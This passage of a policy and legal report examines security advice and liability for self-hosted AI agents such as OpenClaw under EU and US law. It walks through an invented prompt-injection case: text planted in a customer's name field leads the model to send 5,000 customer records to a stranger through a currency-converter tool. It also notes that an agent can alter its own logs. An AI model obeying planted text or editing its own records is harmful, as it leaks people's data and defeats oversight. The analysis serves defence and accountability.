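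The industry ministry's vulnerability-sharing platform then published six things to do and six to avoid, which Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces in full. "Lobster" is OpenClaw's nickname in China. The advice covers office work, software development, personal assistants and financial trading. For a personal assistant, the platform recommends limiting access to necessary folders, encrypting stored keys, and either banning dangerous commands or requiring a second confirmation before they run.

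The platform tells users to avoid skills that ask them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. Someone who followed this rule would probably have avoided many of the ClawHavoc skills, which told users to install another program first. But the rule would also exclude some useful skills, and it wouldn't catch a malicious skill that quietly sends credentials to an outside address. The platform also tells users not to let OpenClaw read untrusted documents, which would rule out most incoming email.

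The emergency response centre and an industry association issued further guidelines on 22 March. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and never on an everyday work computer, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. Cui also reports that a centre under China's police ministry said in an alert that OpenClaw didn't require authentication for remote access. That claim was too broad, since most of the instances Censys had observed in January required a token.

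The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells individuals to keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data, run it under an account with few permissions, and update it promptly. It says organisations should also use several narrow agents instead of one with broad access, test that approval prompts appear when they should, and rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy instead of just restarting it, because poisoned memory survives a restart.

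### One person in three roles

The national warnings reach individuals, but the longer, more detailed documents mostly assume that different people do different jobs. In a company, an employee might request an agent, an administrator would decide what it can access, and a manager would approve its riskier actions. A developer who runs OpenClaw on a laptop does all three jobs, so nobody else can catch a careless permission choice from setup when the approval prompt appears.

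Some of the advice makes little sense for a developer working alone. The Five Eyes agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs. On an ordinary OpenClaw installation, the agent's commands run under the same account as the program that writes the logs, so the agent can usually change them. The developer could send a copy to another machine, but would still have to read it, and few people will check their own agent's logs unless something has already gone wrong.

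Other measures, such as a separate user account, a read-only database role and a second mailbox, work well for one person because nobody has to watch the agent. But they take time and some knowledge to set up, and many people install an agent to avoid that kind of work.

### Where a control could reach that person

Employers, model providers, registries, operating system makers and the agent's developers could each put some of these limits in place instead of the user, with different trade-offs for openness and privacy.

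An employer can ban an agent from work computers. China has reportedly done this for government bodies, state-owned companies and major banks, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw usage surges, UGM expert warns of data security risks* (2026). A ban is easy to understand, but it also stops careful uses, and an employee may run the agent on a home laptop connected to the same work email. Employers can instead inspect computers for agents and their settings, which is fairly intrusive if they also inspect an agent's memory, since it may contain private messages. Neither approach covers people who work alone.

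Model providers can reach many more people, because most OpenClaw users rely on a remote model. A provider could block requests that look like the result of a prompt injection. It already receives the text, but checking it all for suspicious behaviour would mean closer surveillance of people's files and messages. A provider could also refuse to serve agents it considered unsafe, which would give it power over which open-source agents people can use. Users could avoid these checks by running a model at home, and no provider can stop a malicious script that runs without the model reading it.

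A registry could scan and review each skill before publishing it. Users would give up little privacy, though the registry may learn what they install. The main drawback is less openness, because a slow review discourages volunteers and a strict one may favour established companies over unknown authors. Fast review is less reliable, and most of the MCP registries that OX Security tried accepted its malicious test entry. Users could still install a skill from a link, which preserves their freedom but lets them bypass the review. Governments could monitor public tools, as Stein proposes, but that would reveal trends without stopping a bad installation.

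Operating systems can enforce limits on everything an agent does on the computer, including commands that never reach the model. Windows and Linux already have features that isolate a program, and the NSA recommends using them for MCP tools. Most users lack a simple way to give an agent its own identity and choose which folders it can access, as they choose which phone apps can see their photos. The operating system could check permissions on the machine, so its maker wouldn't need to see any files. The risk to openness is that a company might grant useful permissions only to agents it has approved. A developer who changed OpenClaw's code might then need the company's consent to run it.

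Safer defaults in the agent itself would probably have the fewest drawbacks. OpenClaw's maintainers could turn on the sandbox and approval prompts for new installations without collecting any data, and anyone could still change the settings or the code. The agent would be less convenient, because tasks such as the `psql` query would fail until the user adjusted the sandbox. Some people would turn it off at the first error, but they would at least have chosen to do so. Singapore's agency, quoting an earlier government case study, says that accepting the risks of broader access "should be an intentional decision".

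Even good default settings on a laptop can't limit what an agent does in the online accounts it is signed in to. For example, only the email service can offer a permission to read messages but not delete them, or hold deleted messages for a few days in case the user has given the agent full access to the mailbox.

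## Who answers when a local agent causes harm

Most of the controls that could limit a local agent are optional. If nobody has put them in place and the agent causes harm, general rules on privacy, products, contracts and negligence determine who is liable. Few of these rules were written with agents in mind, and applying them to a hypothetical case shows how unevenly they fit.

### One leak and six parties

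Suppose the developer from the billing example now freelances for a small EU company that sells subscriptions to individuals. The developer runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on a laptop, with a remote model and few restrictions. The agent converts currencies using an MCP server that an honest volunteer wrote and the developer installed from a registry.

The developer asks for last week's failed renewals in euros. One customer has typed instructions for the model into the name field, and the model follows them. It passes the currency converter the names, email addresses and payment histories of 5,000 customers, along with a stranger's web address. The converter should only contact a site with exchange rates, but its author never restricted the addresses it accepts, so it sends the records to the stranger's address.

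| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent reads text that customers write and can act without asking | Used a sandbox and a narrower database role |
| Client | A freelancer's laptop has a login to every customer record | Issued a narrower login and asked about tools |
| Agent project | Users connect the agent to private data, and models can be misled | Turned on stricter defaults |
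| Server author | Unrestricted addresses are a well-known flaw | Added a list of allowed addresses |
| Registry | Strangers submit the code it lists | Scanned for the flaw before listing |
| Model provider | Planted text sometimes works on its model | Trained the model further or filtered the request |

The developer knew the most about the whole arrangement, while the volunteer knew the least about how anyone would use the converter. Legal responsibility depends partly on what each person knew, but also on who handles the data and who is in business.

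### The client and the developer under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, holds the client primarily responsible as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the customers' data. The developer handles the data on the client's behalf and is therefore normally a processor.

Article 28 requires a written contract between the client and the developer, and the developer may bring in another processor only with the client's authorisation. A model provider that receives customer records as tool results is probably such a processor. If the client never authorised it, the developer may have broken the rules with the first query, even if no data leaked.

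Both also have to take security measures appropriate to the risk. Guidance such as the Five Eyes document doesn't bind them, but a regulator could use it to judge what was reasonable. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted in a way the controller couldn't reasonably be taken to have agreed to. That exception might help a client that didn't know about the agent.

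After the leak, the developer must tell the client without undue delay. The client has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the client must also tell the customers. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reported in August 2026 that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

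Customers can claim compensation under Article 82, including for distress. The developer is liable only for breaching a processor's own duties or departing from the client's instructions. If the developer and the client are both liable, a customer can claim the full amount from either, who can then recover a share from the other. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that around €100 could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over personal data. If all 5,000 customers received that much, the total would be €500,000, though most people never sue.

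The GDPR hardly applies to the agent project or the volunteer, because writing software that other people use to handle data doesn't count as handling it. If the volunteer ran the converter as a remote service, the records would pass through the volunteer's own machine, and the volunteer would probably be a processor too, with their own security duties.

### Why the new product rules don't cover the leak

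A customer might prefer to sue whoever made the faulty software. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness.

The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have excluded that day, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". An agent that reached the market earlier stays under the old rules, which didn't clearly cover software. A later release might count as a new product if it changed enough.

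The directive would not cover this leak even if the agent were brand new. It covers injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces the explanatory recitals, which distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and leave privacy infringements to other laws. A customer could perhaps claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but the client couldn't claim at all because the directive compensates only natural persons.

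A customer with a valid claim would also need a defendant, and the directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, a non-profit's free software normally falls under this exclusion, but not if users must pay or hand over personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability.

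The directive therefore doesn't cover the volunteer's converter, and it probably doesn't cover an agent that a foundation gives away. It probably doesn't cover the registry either, because although it can apply to online platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, a volunteer who gives away a converter isn't trading. The model provider may still be liable, since it sells access to software. The customer would have to prove that the model lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the provider could reply that even the best models sometimes follow planted instructions.

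### Who has to report the flaw

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). It must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The security company Citadelo points out that these duties also cover products that have been on the market for years.

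In the invented case, a stranger exploited the converter's missing address check. A company that sold the converter would have to report the exploitation to the authorities, which would help them warn other users but wouldn't compensate anyone. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover individual volunteer developers, so the volunteer wouldn't have to report it.

Foundations get an intermediate category, the open-source software steward. The law firm DLA Piper summarises a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports certain open-source products intended for commercial activities. A foundation behind an agent that businesses build on would probably qualify. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) shows that a steward needs a documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and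 effective vulnerability handling. Regulators can't fine a steward for breaking the rules.

It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. TechTarget includes them in the September deadline. But that date applies to Article 14, which covers manufacturers' reports. Article 24, which extends the duty to stewards, applies from December 2027, like most of the Act. On a strict reading, stewards don't have to report until then.

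A project can also lose its non-commercial status. According to Open Source For You, the Commission's July 2026 guidance treats a project as commercial if, for example, it sells an enterprise edition or effectively requires donations for essential updates. Individual contributors are less likely to be held responsible. The law firm Linklaters reported that the earlier draft based responsibility on who publishes and controls a project, not on who has technical permission to change its code.

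### What the AI Act adds

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions, or fall under the transparency duties in Article 50. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that such exemptions have limits.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents that can interact with people, including coding agents. Such an agent has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. An open-source agent that answers its owner's brother by iMessage would therefore probably fall under Article 50. The converter wouldn't, because it is only a component.

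The provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, has to build these disclosures into the system. Someone who assembles parts can become a provider. The Commission's examples of providers include an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use and a company that modifies somebody else's system and puts it into service under its own name. A freelancer who installs a finished agent and connects one converter probably isn't a provider, but one who combines an agent, a model and several servers into "Acme's billing assistant" for a client probably is. The guidelines give no clear dividing line between these two cases.

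In the invented case, the developer is more likely a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats freelance work as professional. If the client had chosen the agent and controlled its use, the client would be the deployer even though a freelancer operated it.

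None of this would have prevented the leak. The transparency duties concern what people know about an AI, not where it sends a customer table. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems include cybersecurity. Querying failed renewals isn't on the high-risk list, though using the agent to judge customers' creditworthiness probably would be. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

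The AI Act also gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Injured people therefore have to rely on national contract and negligence law where the GDPR and the product rules don't cover the harm.

### The same leak in the United States

Every US state requires companies to notify people about certain data breaches, but the country has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so more depends on the contract between the client and the developer. A typical contract might require the developer to keep customer data confidential and cover the client's losses up to a limit. If the limit were the developer's $10,000 fee and a leak cost the client $200,000, the client would normally bear the other $190,000.

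Someone without a contract could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. In many states, the economic loss rule bars such claims when the harm is purely financial. Customers who sue in federal court also have to show concrete harm, which is difficult under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* if nobody has misused their leaked data.

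The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer access, is aimed at intruders. The stranger who planted the text may well have broken it. The developer probably didn't, because the developer was allowed to read the records, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Act also expressly bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, which protects the agent project and the volunteer.

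Open-source licences give volunteer authors further protection. OpenClaw's MIT licence, which many small projects also use, provides the software "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability. A court would probably enforce this disclaimer against the developer, except perhaps for deliberate or grossly negligent harm. The client's customers never accepted the licence, but they would have to show that a volunteer they had never dealt with owed them a duty of care.

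Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim.

No published judgment in the EU or the United States appears to divide the loss from a self-hosted agent among parties like these. The closest decisions concern other kinds of AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's false statement about refunds and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This supports holding the business that uses an AI responsible, but the airline had no volunteer or separate agent project to blame. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, over an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts, raises the separate question of whether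 the user's permission is enough when the website's owner objects.

### A hobbyist, an employee and a company

Suppose the developer instead uses the agent at home to watch emails from a child's school, and it leaks other parents' addresses. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so the developer would have no 72-hour deadline to report the leak and would face no fine under it. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused this exemption to a woman who put details about fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. She published them deliberately, so a court might treat an accidental leak differently. The other parents might still have a claim under national privacy or negligence law. The exemption doesn't cover the model provider, because it is running a business.

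If the home agent deleted the family's photos, the Product Liability Directive would cover that kind of loss, including the cost of recovering the files, unless a free backup existed. But a non-commercial agent project would still be outside the directive, so the hobbyist would probably have nobody to claim from.

If an employee installs the agent at work without permission, the employer remains the controller, and the customers can still seek compensation from it. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority caused the damage. A written ban helps the employer less if it never enforced the ban, for example by blocking unapproved programs on work computers. National employment law determines whether the employer can then recover money from the employee. German law, for instance, usually protects employees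 from the full cost of a slight mistake.

The employee's motive could matter too. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court found the supermarket chain Morrisons not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked payroll data out of a grudge. An employer would find it harder to avoid liability on that ground when an employee installs an agent to finish work faster, because that is much closer to doing their job.

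The product rules matter most when a company sells a packaged version. If it combines the agent, a model and the converter into a paid home assistant under its own name, it becomes the manufacturer under both the Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, and the provider under the AI Act. If a flaw in the converter then destroys a buyer's photos, the company is liable, though the converter's volunteer author still isn't. The directive doesn't let the company exclude this liability in its terms, and under the recitals a warning label doesn't make a defective product safe. The company also can't use the directive to recover the money from the volunteer.

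The company would also have to report exploited flaws. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes that small and very small firms get limited relief if they miss the 24-hour warning deadline. But if the packaged agent leaked a business client's records, the product directive would help the client no more than before, and the client would have to rely on its contract with the company.

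### Should unpaid maintainers have duties?

The main argument for imposing a duty on the volunteer is that one line of code could have stopped the leak, yet in most versions of the case the volunteer pays nothing. The volunteer can fix the converter once for everyone, whereas thousands of users would each have to find the flaw, and most can't read the code. A duty might also discourage people from publishing servers they don't intend to maintain.

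However, the volunteer earns nothing from the converter, so they can't spread the cost of a claim over its users or easily pay for insurance. One €500,000 claim could ruin them. They also can't control how people use the converter. It is harmless when it handles only prices, and the developer put it within reach of 5,000 customer records. If volunteers were liable, many would probably stop publishing, and some would stop fixing useful servers that people have already installed.

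Another objection is that a legal duty to assess every security report could take up all of a lone maintainer's free time. OpenClaw receives many invalid reports, but it has OpenAI's support to help sort through them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a duty would lead to better code or just less of it. Nobody has good evidence on this for MCP servers. The EU's compromise places the heaviest duties on companies that make money from the software, lighter ones on organised stewards, and none on individuals. This seems sensible for honest mistakes, because the company that sells the packaged assistant can pay someone to check the converter. The compromise doesn't protect deliberate attackers, since whoever put the backdoor in postmark-mcp could face criminal charges and civil claims whatever the licence said.

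The compromise leaves some victims with nobody to sue. The European Parliament and Council allowed but did not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases in which nobody is liable under the directive. Such a scheme could pay the hobbyist who lost the family photos without bankrupting a volunteer.

### When the only logs are on the laptop

All these rules depend on establishing what happened. In the invented case, the fullest record is on the laptop of the developer, who may be at fault and could delete it. The agent could also alter it. The client's database log shows only the developer's login, and the converter may have logged nothing. The model provider may have the conversation, but Anthropic, for example, normally keeps commercial users' Claude Code data for only 30 days, whereas a person can bring a product liability claim up to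 three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

Running the request again may not help, because the model can produce a different output the second time and its provider may have withdrawn that version. The agent's own explanation is not a substitute either, as the PocketOS "confession" showed.

Missing logs hurt the client more than the other parties because the GDPR requires it to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The Court of Justice confirmed this burden of proof in 2023 and added that a leak doesn't by itself prove the measures inadequate. A client whose measures were appropriate may therefore lose a case because it has no records to prove it.

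In a product liability case, the injured person normally has to prove the claim. A court can presume a defect if the company that sells the home assistant withholds relevant evidence, but not if the company has none because it collects no data from its users' computers. A design that protects the buyer's privacy can therefore make the buyer's claim harder to prove. Two other presumptions may help the buyer, though the company can try to rebut them. A court can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the buyer shows that it is likely.

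American courts can order both sides to hand over evidence and can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. The harshest penalties require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A developer who reinstalled the agent after a leak to get back to work might therefore destroy the best record of it without facing those penalties.

The client could reduce the problem by requiring the agent to send its log to a system where the developer can't edit it. A full log would create a second copy of the customers' data, which could also leak. A smaller log could record only the time, the tool, the destination and a fingerprint of the data. In this case, the smaller log could show that the converter had contacted an outside address, but not why the model had called the converter. To show why, someone would also have to keep the text the customer typed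 into the name field.
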